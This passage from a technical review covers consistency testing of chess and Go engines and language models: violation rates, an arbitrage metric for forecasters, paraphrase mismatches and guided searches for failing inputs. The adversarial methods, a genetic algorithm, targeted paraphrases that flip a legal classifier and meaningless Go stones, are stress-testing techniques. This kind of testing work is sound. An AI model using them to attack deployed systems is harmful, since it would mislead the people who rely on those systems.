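| 0.1 | 5.2 times | 0.79 | about 330 times | about 1.1 million |
| 0.25 | 6.7 times | 0.91 | about 160 times | about 500,000 |

These totals extrapolate far beyond what the team measured. The last row also depends heavily on rounding, because a published rate of 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%. Allowing for this at both ends, k could be between 0.7 and 1.1, and the increase in visits could be between about 60-fold and 700-fold. In their post, Fluri and colleagues summarise the trend more simply, saying that the violation rate halves each time the number of visits quadruples, which corresponds to k = 0.5.

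The worst violations may still exist despite the zeros in the last column. If the team used all 400,000 positions at each setting, the true rate could still be about seven in a million, as with the colour swap earlier. At 400 visits, roughly 40 positions had a difference above 0.75. If that number had fallen by a factor of 6.7, about six would have remained at 3,200 visits. Finding none suggests that the largest differences disappear faster than the power law for smaller ones would predict, but it can't show where their rate ends up. On pawnless boards at 1,600 visits, a random sample of 50,000 found no difference above 1.0, but a guided search covered in a later section found one.

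### Stockfish at the same playing strength

Changing the number of visits changes both Leela's strength and how much it searches, so this experiment can't show which of the two makes it more consistent. Stockfish helps separate them. It takes less computation than Leela to evaluate each position, and the version that Fluri and colleagues tested could use either a small neural network or an older evaluation function written by hand.

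They first matched the engines' strength by playing sets of at least 1,000 games and adjusting how many positions Stockfish examined until it scored about as many points as Leela did with 400 visits. Stockfish needed about 81,000 positions per move with its neural network and about 4.1 million with the handwritten function. They then ran the same four checks, and later repeated them with the handwritten function limited to 81,000 positions. The table gives the share of differences above 0.25.

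| Check | Leela, 400 visits | Stockfish, network, 81,000 | Stockfish, handwritten, 4.1 million | Stockfish, handwritten, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended moves | 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 0.01% | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced moves | 0.05% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformations | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

Fluri and colleagues warn against comparing the first column directly with the others, because the two engines scale their evaluations differently. Leela gives exactly 1 or −1 only when it has found a forced checkmate, but Stockfish reaches those values as soon as a win or loss is likely enough, which stretches the differences between its evaluations.

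Comparing Stockfish with itself avoids most of this problem. The two middle columns show equally strong versions, but at this threshold the one with the handwritten evaluation function fails each check less often, about a third as often on three of the four. The last column shows a version that would lose a large majority of its games against the neural network version at the same search size, yet it is about as consistent as that version on recommended moves and mirroring. Consistency therefore did not closely track playing strength in these comparisons. The team took this as slight evidence that the amount of search matters more for consistency than the quality of the evaluation function.

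Search also helps some engines more than others. Giving the handwritten version about 50 times as many positions to examine reduced its recommended-move violations from 4.4% to 1.6%. If this also follows a power law, k is only about 0.26, compared with 0.91 for Leela at the same nominal threshold. For board transformations, k is about 0.6. Leela's exponents are therefore poor predictors of how another system will improve, even in the same game.

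Endgames show the same unevenness in correctness. Tablebases are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) used them to count moves that gave up a win or a draw. Without search, Stockfish failed in 1.63% of winning positions with a king and rook on each side, compared with 0.23% for Leela. Leela did worse with a king and queen against a king and bishop, at 0.38% compared with 0.11% for Stockfish. A search of up to 400 nodes sharply reduced both engines' mistakes in the four groups of positions tested with search.

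### The dispute over Stockfish's inconsistencies

There is also disagreement about whether Stockfish's violations matter. In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and reported non-negligible deviations on every check. The checks included reflecting the board, swapping the colours, playing the recommended move, and replacing a piece with a better one, which should never make a position worse.

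Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* and at first got similar results. In both studies, a disagreement between two evaluations x and y counts only if it exceeds both an absolute threshold in centipawns and a threshold for the relative difference, |x − y| / (|x| + |y|). Evaluations of 50 and 250 centipawns differ by 200, a relative difference of 0.67. Evaluations of 1,000 and 1,200 also differ by 200, but the relative difference is only 0.09, and in practice both mean a won game. On the colour-swap check, Martin and colleagues found violations in 30.93% of cases with thresholds of 10 centipawns and 0.05, and in 10.48% with thresholds of 100 centipawns and 0.5.

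They objected to the original study's search depth of only 10 half-moves and to its test positions, many of which were randomly generated boards, endgames or checkmate puzzles. Four titled players they interviewed all said a depth of 10 was too low for any use.

Raising the depth to 15 or 20 on the original positions did not have the effect they expected: it increased colour-swap violations by 6.9 percentage points on average across the thresholds, and slightly reduced violations under reflection. On about 600 positions from real games, with the depth kept at 10, colour-swap violations became more common at strict thresholds but fell from around 10% to around 1% at loose ones.

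Combining the two changes produced the large drop. On 21,000 positions from the chess site Lichess, at depth 20, the violation rate for reflected boards averaged 3.4% across the thresholds and was close to zero at absolute thresholds above 30 centipawns. Stockfish 16 gave broadly similar results. The rates measured in both studies can therefore be correct, since the studies used different distributions of positions and different amounts of search.

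Martin and colleagues also looked for the cause in Stockfish's code. The program lists legal moves in an order that depends on the squares involved, so a reflected board produces a differently ordered list. Because Stockfish uses what it has already examined to decide which lines to skip, a new order can lead it to search different lines and reach a different evaluation. When they forced the same order on both boards, 95% of the colour-swap differences on random positions and 64% on Lichess positions disappeared at depth 10. At depth 20, this eliminated only 10% and 5% of the differences, respectively, although it reduced about half of them to less than 0.4.

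The largest gaps arose when Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board but not on its mirror image. This happened in 0.4% of the Lichess positions and more than 3% of the random ones. Using the same move order nearly closed the gap in about 60% of these Lichess cases and 45% of the random ones. The researchers could not explain the rest, but the ones they inspected by hand tended to have very high scores, where missing the mate may not lose the game.

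They conclude that the behaviour is "a feature, not a bug". A patch could make the order symmetrical, but it would slow the engine without making it play better, which is a good reason for Stockfish's developers to leave the code alone. But when the two evaluations disagree, at least one is still wrong, whatever the cause. Much of the dispute is about whether "fault" should mean a wrong answer or something worth repairing.

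### Enough search for one position, and for all of them

Martin and colleagues also make the stronger claim that, for any given position, the differences vanish beyond some depth. This must be true in principle, because chess is finite and a search to the end of every line would give the exact result on both boards. But no computer can run such a search from an ordinary middlegame position, so the practical question is whether the differences vanish within a depth that an engine can reach.

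The evidence for that is a sample of 200 realistic positions, which Stockfish searched without a depth limit for up to 15 minutes each. It reached such a depth in every position. By the rule for empty results given earlier, 200 successes rule out only failure rates above about 1.5%. A tester also can't be sure that a difference that has disappeared won't return at a greater depth. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, the evaluations of the original and colour-swapped boards agreed at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, Stockfish put White ahead by 0.66 pawns on the first board and Black ahead by 2.17 on the second, when the two leads should have been equal. The check passed at depth 21, failed at 22 and 24, and then passed at every depth from 25 to 30, the last one reported.

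Even if every position settles at some reachable depth, no single practical depth may be enough for all of them. A tester could find the depth at which the slowest of the 200 positions settled and search everything to that depth, but the next position might need more. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) gives examples from Leela's endgames. In one winning position, Leela needed about 12,000 visits before it stopped choosing a move that only draws. In another, it needed about 2,700 visits to settle on the winning move. The commenter on Fluri and colleagues' post found that one of the mirrored failures reported there also disappeared at roughly 12,000 visits.

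The claim also fits Leela's power law. Suppose that each position has some number of visits beyond which its evaluations agree. The violation rate at v visits is then the share of positions that need more than v. Every position could need only a finite number of visits, and this share could still be above zero at any practical budget. If the power law continued indefinitely with k below 1, the average number of visits needed would be infinite, because the few positions that need very many visits would dominate the average. An opponent facing an engine with a fixed budget needs only one position that requires more visits than that.

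A fixed search budget can eliminate mistakes when the domain is small. Haque and colleagues tested Leela on every nontrivial endgame with three or four pieces, counting moves that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. With 400 visits, the stronger of their two networks made no mistakes in any of the roughly 54,000 three-piece positions. Because the test covered all of them, sampling could not have missed any mistakes. With a king and pawn on each side, 423 mistakes remained among 4.7 million positions. In the winning positions of that group, the error rate fell from 0.010% at 400 visits to 0.0015% at 1,600, faster than Leela's recommended-move violations fell over the same range.

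## Random-sampling tests of language models

Fluri and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of positions to measure Leela's rarest contradictions, but only a few dozen questions to measure contradictions in language models. In 2023 they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor GPT-4 about future events and applied four checks to the answers. The table shows how often each model's answers exceeded the severity threshold of 0.2.

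| Check | Rule | Question sets | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Different wordings get the same probability | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years never move the wrong way, as when fewer people have climbed Everest by 2032 than by 2028 | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
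| Bayes' rule | Pr(A given B) · Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) · Pr(A) | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 cut the first three rates by factors of 2.5 to 5. Violations of Bayes' rule fell only from 35 to 30 out of 51, a drop that could easily be chance. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that more complex checks may keep exposing failures even after models improve drastically.

Part of the difference comes from the scoring, though. For Bayes' rule, the severity is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% and 40% for the probabilities on one side of the rule, and 45% and 35% for those on the other. The products are 0.20 and about 0.16, which counts as a strong violation, whereas a gap of almost 20 percentage points in the negation check does not. But the scoring doesn't explain the whole difference.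 The average negation gap shrank from 0.34 to 0.10. If every difference between the products had shrunk by the same factor, the average Bayes score would have fallen from 0.28 to about 0.15, but it fell only to 0.25.

Violation rates depend on the task as much as on the check. GPT-3.5-turbo failed half of the negation tests but was fairly consistent when deciding whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. Fluri and colleagues made ten altered versions of each suspect's criminal record, each clearly better or clearly worse than the original. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the simple inputs, which contain only a handful of features.

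### The arbitrage metric

Ad hoc scores like these are hard to compare across checks. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores every check with the same arbitrage metric, which is the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecaster.

The metric treats the forecaster's probabilities as prices in a betting market. If the prices never moved, any inconsistency would allow unlimited profit, because the bettor could repeat the same bets forever. The metric therefore assumes a market maker that adjusts its prices as people bet and pays according to a logarithmic rule. A bettor who moves the price of a question from q to p receives

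- log p − log q if the answer turns out to be yes,
- log(1 − p) − log(1 − q) if it turns out to be no.

A negative amount is a loss. For the negation check, suppose that the forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite. The bettor moves the two prices to a consistent pair, p and 1 − p. If the event happens, the two bets together pay

2 log p − log a − log(1 − b),

and if it doesn't, they pay

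2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − a) − log b.

Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit, which is the smaller of the two, is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

p / (1 − p) = √( a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b) ),

and putting this p back into either expression gives the guaranteed profit

V = −2 log( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

When a and b add up to 1, the sum inside the logarithm is 1, so the profit is zero. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the bettor moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and, whatever happens, gains 0.01 (one cent if the market maker's stakes are in dollars). Paleka and colleagues use a profit of 0.01 as the severity threshold for all their checks.

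Inconsistencies of the same size cost the forecaster more near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of almost six cents. This seems reasonable, because the first forecast implies an 11% chance of the opposite event and the second gives it 1%. In relative terms, that is a much larger disagreement than 50% against 60%. The threshold is also stricter than the one from 2023, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable. Forecasts of 50% and 70%, which would just reach the old threshold, allow a profit of more than four cents.

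### Ten checks on forecasting models

Paleka and colleagues wrote ten checks of this kind. They had GPT-4o turn forecasting questions into sets of logically related ones, and used another model call to reject sets that didn't have the intended structure. The table gives violation rates for three forecasters: GPT-4o-mini, which answered directly; o1-mini, an early reasoning model; and GPT-4o, which was told to reason before answering. The first two were tested on questions drawn from news articles, and GPT-4o on synthetic questions about events up to 2028, so its column is not directly comparable with the others.

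| Check | Rule | GPT-4o-mini | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) if A implies B | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Or | Pr(A or B) is at least the larger of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at most their sum | 13% | 48% | 36% |
| And | Pr(A and B) is at most the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at least Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Paraphrase | Pr(A) = Pr(B) if A and B mean the same | 27% | 53% | 37% |
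| Expected evidence | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) · Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) · Pr(not B) | 27% | 45% | 35% |
| And–or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) | 38% | 57% | 46% |
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 43% | 52% | 49% |
| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) | 75% | 63% | 58% |
| Two-step conditional | Pr(A) · Pr(B given A) · Pr(C given A and B) = Pr(A and B and C) | 85% | 54% | 65% |
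| Conditional | Pr(A) · Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 88% | 66% | 66% |

A single model's violation rate can range from 10% to 88%, depending on the check. GPT-4o-mini did best on the three rules that require only an inequality, which many wrong forecasts also satisfy. The rules it failed most often are equations that connect three or four answers.

On the same news questions, the reasoning model o1-mini failed seven of the ten checks more often than GPT-4o-mini did. It did better only on the three checks that GPT-4o-mini failed most. The two models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how reasoning affects consistency. Some of the violations may also come from faulty question sets that the filter missed.

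### Paraphrases, model size and reasoning

Alibaba's Qwen 3 family allows a cleaner comparison because it has six sizes of model, each of which can answer with or without long written reasoning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested all twelve combinations, along with several other models, on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math), MATH-500 (harder math), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

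GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, about eight per question on GSM8K. The team discarded any that were too similar to the original or that failed two automatic tests of equal meaning. They ran the models deterministically to exclude random variation between answers, then graded each answer as correct, incorrect or, on the two factual benchmarks, not attempted. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across the wordings. Each table cell gives the accuracy on the original wording and then the mismatch rate, both in percent.

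| Qwen 3 model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 62.7 / 17.7 | 58.9 / 23.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 0.0 / 9.1 |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 84.0 / 12.5 | 90.3 / 11.5 | 21.3 / 20.0 | 0.7 / 28.4 |
| 1.7B | 83.1 / 11.4 | 80.7 / 11.9 | 16.9 / 23.1 | 1.1 / 21.8 |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 90.5 / 7.2 | 98.4 / 1.6 | 53.1 / 17.7 | 1.1 / 13.7 |
| 4B | 90.8 / 5.7 | 90.5 / 7.3 | 35.7 / 19.0 | 1.7 / 20.3 |
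| 4B, reasoning | 95.2 / 3.8 | 99.3 / 3.0 | 67.5 / 10.9 | 1.7 / 18.8 |
| 8B | 93.2 / 4.8 | 81.1 / 8.4 | 47.4 / 15.7 | 3.0 / 16.3 |
| 8B, reasoning | 95.9 / 2.8 | 100.0 / 2.2 | 72.9 / 8.0 | 2.3 / 20.2 |
| 14B | 94.6 / 3.3 | 94.4 / 5.6 | 62.6 / 11.7 | 5.0 / 16.3 |
| 14B, reasoning | 95.5 / 3.1 | 99.3 / 2.9 | 76.1 / 9.9 | 3.2 / 19.2 |
| 32B | 94.2 / 4.1 | 92.5 / 6.2 | 65.2 / 13.7 | 4.2 / 15.0 |
| 32B, reasoning | 95.4 / 3.1 | 100.0 / 2.1 | 81.8 / 9.5 | 3.8 / 20.5 |

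Larger models are generally more consistent, but most of the gain comes before the largest size. Without reasoning, going from 14B to 32B slightly raised the mismatch rate on three of the four benchmarks. Reasoning lowered the rate at every size on GSM8K, MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, but raised it at four of the six sizes on SimpleQA.

The SimpleQA result probably has to do with guessing. Without reasoning, the 32B model answered 68% of the questions incorrectly and declined to answer 28%. With reasoning, it answered 50% incorrectly and declined 46%. When a model is about as likely to guess as to decline, a change of wording can more easily switch its response between the two. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the team counted an answer only when enough of its grading models agreed on the grade. On TruthfulQA, for example, this left the 32B model with 388 usable questions without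 reasoning and 275 with it.

Average accuracy does not show most of this instability. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7B model without reasoning scored 16.9% both on the original wording and under a majority vote across wordings. But the vote lost 22 correct answers and gained 22 others, and in about as many further cases the grade changed between incorrect and not attempted. The 32B model with reasoning, the strongest Qwen setting on this benchmark, answered 81.8% of questions correctly in the original wording, 69.8% in every wording, and 87.6% in at least one wording.

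The mismatch rate also understates how often weak models contradict themselves, because two different wrong answers receive the same grade. When the smallest model without reasoning answered two randomly chosen wordings of a GSM8K question, its answers received different grades 23% of the time but were different numbers 42% of the time. For the 32B model with reasoning, the figures were 8% and 9%.

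For the strongest models, some of the apparent violations may not be real. When human annotators checked a sample of the GSM8K paraphrases, they agreed with the automatic filter in 92.4% of cases. Faghih and colleagues then repeated the test with paraphrases that GPT-5 had also accepted, which raised the agreement to about 97.7%. Qwen's reasoning mode was off for all of these results.

| Model | GSM8K mismatch, original filter | GSM8K mismatch, stricter filter |
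|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |

Under the stricter filter, the weak models' rates hardly changed, but between a third and a half of the two GPT-4.1 models' mismatches disappeared. The overall pattern still holds, as Faghih and colleagues stress. But when a model fails only 2% of the time, a small share of faulty paraphrases can account for much of the measured rate. The 32B model with reasoning answered all 141 original MATH-500 questions correctly but still had three mismatches, too few to distinguish from flaws in the test.

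Faghih and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the filters allow only careful paraphrases, while real users vary their wording more. Nobody chose these paraphrases to make a model fail, unlike those in the next section, which target a legal model's weak point.

### Rotated chessboards and missing answers

Much stronger models than these can fail nearly every item when the inputs are less familiar. *Beyond Accuracy* gave six commercial models from late 2025 written chess positions and asked for evaluations in centipawns, with 500 items in each test. In one test, the researchers rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, which should leave the evaluation unchanged. The best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored the two boards within 300 centipawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The worst, DeepSeek Chat, did so in 1.6%.

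The average gap between the two scores gives a very different impression.

| Model | Average gap, centipawns | Pairs in the average | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 48 | 452 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 87 | 413 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 50 | 450 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 32 | 468 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 104 | 396 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 366 | 134 |

This average is four times worse for GPT-5.1 than for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it includes a pair only if the model scored both boards without claiming a forced checkmate. GPT-5.1 did so for 366 pairs, and in 352 of them the scores differed by more than 300 centipawns, so its failures counted toward its average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed a forced checkmate for at least one board in 274 pairs and left at least one board without a score in another 178. All of those pairs were excluded, so its average covers fewer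 than a tenth of the tests.

Some of the pairs with checkmate claims may have been consistent, with the model claiming the same checkmate on both boards. Both claims would probably still have been wrong, because Stockfish found no forced checkmate in any of these positions at the reference depth.

The missing scores suggest that the models misread the boards. Together, the six models explicitly refused to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the refusals, the model called the position illegal or impossible, and in 818 it said that one side had more than one king, though every board had exactly one king of each colour. The standard notation lists the pieces row by row, usually beginning with Black's end of the board, and a rotation reverses the whole list. The researchers suspect that the models have learned the notation in its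 usual form and can't reliably read it in another.

Milder changes caused fewer failures. GPT-5.1 was consistent on 97.4% of pairs when the second version described the same position in English, 73.2% when it mirrored the position left to right, and 2.8% when it rotated the position. A tester who tried only the English descriptions would have concluded that GPT-5.1 evaluates chess positions very consistently.

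These results are evidence against the idea that capable models always look consistent under random sampling, at least on inputs unlike those common in training. They are weaker evidence about reasoning models, because five of the six models answered without reasoning. The positions were also artificial. The researchers removed the pawns from randomly played games, and in 223 pairs the rotation also removed castling rights, although they kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally. Each model evaluated each board once, so the study can't separate the effect of rotation from random variation. But random variation alone is unlikely to explain failure rates of around 90% or more, because the models did much better on the other tests.

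### Consistency and correctness

A consistency check detects only part of a model's error. Each forecast equals the correct probability plus an error. If the errors are e₁ for an event and e₂ for its opposite, the two forecasts sum to 100% plus e₁ + e₂. If the sum is off by 20 points, at least one forecast is wrong by 10 points or more. But if e₂ = −e₁, the forecasts pass the check however large the errors are. For example, a forecaster that gives 60% to an event with a true chance of 30%, and 40% to its opposite, is consistent but wrong by 30 points on both. Similarly, a model passes a paraphrase check if it makes the same mistake in every wording.

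On SimpleQA, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B had mismatch rates of only 2.6% and 1.8%, but they declined to answer about 96% and 97% of the questions and answered fewer than 1% correctly. GPT-4.1 had by far the highest accuracy, 38.3%, with a mismatch rate of 13.9%. GPT-4.1-mini had half that mismatch rate but answered 80% of the questions incorrectly.

More consistent forecasting models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The correlation between a forecaster's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score was 0.62 on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on news questions. The conditional check had the highest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check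 was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate.

The sample of forecasters was small, and part of the correlation may reflect that better models are better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not much more weakly than average consistency did. *Beyond Accuracy* found a similar link in chess. Excluding rotation, the six models ranked in the same order by consistency as by agreement with Stockfish, except that the top two swapped places.

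Making a model more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini about an event and its opposite, then replaces the forecast with the consistent value p from the formula above. They repeated the procedure on its own output up to four times.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 43% | 9% |
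| Paraphrase violations | 27% | 17% |
| Consequence violations | 10% | 3% |
| And violations | 20% | 65% |
| And–or violations | 38% | 66% |
| Conditional violations | 88% | 96% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.185 | 0.201 |

The procedure nearly eliminated the violations it targeted, but it tripled violations of the "and" rule and made the forecasts less accurate, possibly because the model handles negated questions worse than the originals, so combining the two moves good forecasts closer to bad ones. Combining paraphrases instead cut paraphrase violations from 27% to 3% and slightly improved the Brier score, to 0.175. Overall, the team saw no reliable gain in accuracy or on checks the procedure did not target.

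Fluri and colleagues got a similar result when they prompted GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes' rule violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each increase amounts to only five question sets and may be chance, but there is no sign that the improvement carried over to the other checks. If developers train a model to pass particular checks, its violation rate on those checks may therefore be a poor guide to its other answers, and testers would need to keep some checks out of training.

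## Random sampling and guided search compared on the same model

To measure what a search adds, a tester has to keep the model fixed and change only the way of choosing inputs. Fluri and colleagues did this with Leela at 1,600 visits. They used the check on pawnless boards, where turning the board should not change the evaluation. They first drew 50,000 boards at random, and then let a genetic algorithm choose another 50,000. It works like this:

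1. Create 1,000 random boards on which both sides have the same four pieces and no pawns.
2. Have Leela evaluate each board and a copy rotated by 180 degrees. The difference between the two evaluations is the board's score.
3. Let the boards compete in randomly drawn groups, and keep those with the highest scores.
4. Pair up the survivors at random and let them exchange pieces. For example, if one board has a knight on each side and the other has a bishop on each side, the knights and bishops can trade places.
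5. Change every board slightly at random, for instance by moving a piece to an empty square, replacing a piece on both sides, or giving the turn to the other player.
6. Return to step 2. After 20 generations, or earlier if the search meets a stopping rule, start again with 1,000 new boards.

The algorithm needs only Leela's evaluations. The team ran it three times, with 50,000 boards each time. The last column of the table gives the search gain, calculated from the published percentages.

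| Difference in evaluation | Random | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 8.5% | 0.6 |
| Above 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 1 |
| Above 0.25 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2 to 3 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4 to 10 |
| Above 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 8 to 20 |
| Above 1.0 | 0% | 0% | under 0.01% | 0% | undefined |

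The same search appears to do worse than random sampling at the lowest threshold and much better at the highest. Above 0.75, the random sample contained about 5 boards, and the searches found about 45, 100 and 40. The gain in that row is approximate because the random sample contained so few boards. Random sampling would need about 450,000 boards to find as many as the first search did. The second search also found a board with a difference above 1.0, more than half the width of the scale.

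The search found fewer mild violations partly because its score rewards larger differences. This steers it towards kinds of boards where large differences occur, and mild ones may be less common there. Suppose half of all boards are quiet and half are sharp. Leela's two evaluations differ by 0.06 on 30% of the quiet boards and by 0.8 on 10% of the sharp ones, and agree on the rest. Random sampling then finds differences above 0.05 on 20% of boards and above 0.75 on 5%. A search that tests only sharp boards finds violations on 10% of them at both thresholds, so its gain over random sampling is 0.5 at the lower threshold and 2 at the higher one.

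The comparison may also have been uneven. In their main experiment, Fluri and colleagues took the largest difference across seven rotated or reflected copies of each board, but their genetic algorithm used only the 180-degree rotation. They don't say which method they used for the random column. If they used all seven copies, and each kind of copy causes violations about equally often, the true gains could be up to seven times larger than those in the table. The apparent loss at 0.05 could then be a gain of about 4.

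A gain above 1 is evidence that Leela's severe errors are clustered rather than scattered at random, but it also means the search may have found the same mistake many times. With 1,000 boards and 20 generations, 50,000 positions may come from as few as three starting populations. Some of the random changes also rotate the whole board. A board rotated by 180 degrees forms the same pair as its parent, so it gets the same score. The 45 severe violations from the first search could represent far fewer separate weaknesses, although each is still a real error.

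The choice of inputs mattered more than a fourfold increase in Leela's visits. On random boards, going from 400 to 1,600 visits reduced the share of differences above 0.75 from 0.02% to 0.01%. Searching for boards instead of sampling them at random, still at 1,600 visits, raised it to about 0.1%. A tester who used random sampling at 400 visits and search at 1,600 would wrongly conclude that Leela had become several times less consistent. The published search results cover only 1,600 visits, so they can't show whether the increase from using search grows or shrinks as Leela gets stronger.

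### Paraphrasing the most important fact in a legal case

A tester who can see inside a model may not need a long search. Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a breach of human rights. The classifier encodes each fact in a case with a small language model trained on legal text, weights the facts, and combines them into a probability. Its predictions were right in about 82% of cases.

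The researchers had GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase one fact at a time in 500 cases, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. In the random test, they chose ten facts from each case and paraphrased each one three times. The classifier was very consistent, and its verdict flipped only in some cases where its original probability was close to 50%. In the guided test, they paraphrased only the fact with the largest weight, again three times. This flipped the verdict in half of the cases where the classifier had originally found no breach.

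The search found the right fact by inspecting the weights only once. This works because the classifier largely ignores facts with small weights, so rewording a randomly chosen fact usually has little effect. The gain from searching is probably large, but nobody can calculate it because the team did not publish an overall flip rate for the random test.

Flips in the other direction were much rarer, at 7%. The classifier is heavily biased towards finding a breach, so a small change in wording may be enough to reverse a "no breach" verdict. Some flips may also have occurred because the paraphrases used vocabulary unfamiliar to a classifier trained on court documents. In one of the team's examples, "the first applicant" became "the primary petitioner" and a "second-hand car" became a "used automobile". Changing a verdict for that reason is still an error, but a tester who kept to the court's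 usual wording might have found fewer flips. The classifier is also small and specialised, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about current language models.

### Meaningless stones on a Go board

*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested Go engines by adding one or two stones to positions from recorded games. The added stones had to be meaningless, so the winning chances and the best move should have stayed about the same.

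The rules of chess guarantee that rotating the board preserves the correct evaluation, but no simple rule guarantees that a Go stone is meaningless. The team therefore judged stones with KataGo's 40-block network, the strongest they had, using 800 visits. They call this network the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if playing it instead of passing changed the examiner's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also allowed stones only in areas that clearly belonged to one player, where an extra stone usually wastes a turn.

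The examiner could make the same mistake as the engine under test. To reduce this risk, the team had the examiner evaluate the altered board both directly and after the move that had been best on the original board, then keep whichever result was better for the player to move. This let the team test KataGo against an examiner that used the same network.

There were two kinds of attack. A *value attack* succeeds if the engine's estimate of the winning chances is within 0.15 of the examiner's on the original board but differs from the examiner's by at least 0.5 on the altered one. A *policy attack* succeeds if the engine chooses a sound move on the original board but a move that reduces its winning chances by at least 0.5 on the altered one.

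An average game offers about 600,000 altered boards, and running the examiner on all of them would be very slow. Most can be ruled out with a short calculation. Let V be the examiner's value for the original board, V′ its value for the altered board, and v′ the tested engine's value for the altered board. A value attack requires |v′ − V′| ≥ 0.5, and the stones are meaningless only if |V − V′| ≤ 0.1. Together, these imply

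|v′ − V| ≥ 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The examiner has already calculated V, so checking this condition takes only one answer from the tested engine. More than 99% of altered boards fail it, so the examiner can skip them. When the tested engine was a network without look-ahead, the whole method was usually over 100 times faster than brute force.

The filter reduces the examiner's work, but the tested engine must still be run on every board the search reaches. The search is therefore closer to a systematic sweep of a well-chosen set of boards than to the genetic algorithm used on Leela. Without a random baseline, its search gain can't be calculated.

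### More visits make the sweep harder

Lan and colleagues ran both attacks on KataGo with 1 to 50 visits, using 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, had played against itself. They first tried adding one stone, then two. An attack on a game succeeds if it finds at least one altered board that causes KataGo to make a mistake. The query columns give the average number of boards KataGo evaluated.

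| Visits | Value attack: games | Value attack: queries | Policy attack: games | Policy attack: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1,016 | 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 95% | 4,454 | 100% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 95% | 6,501 | 100% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 89% | 18,516 | 100% | 12,466 |
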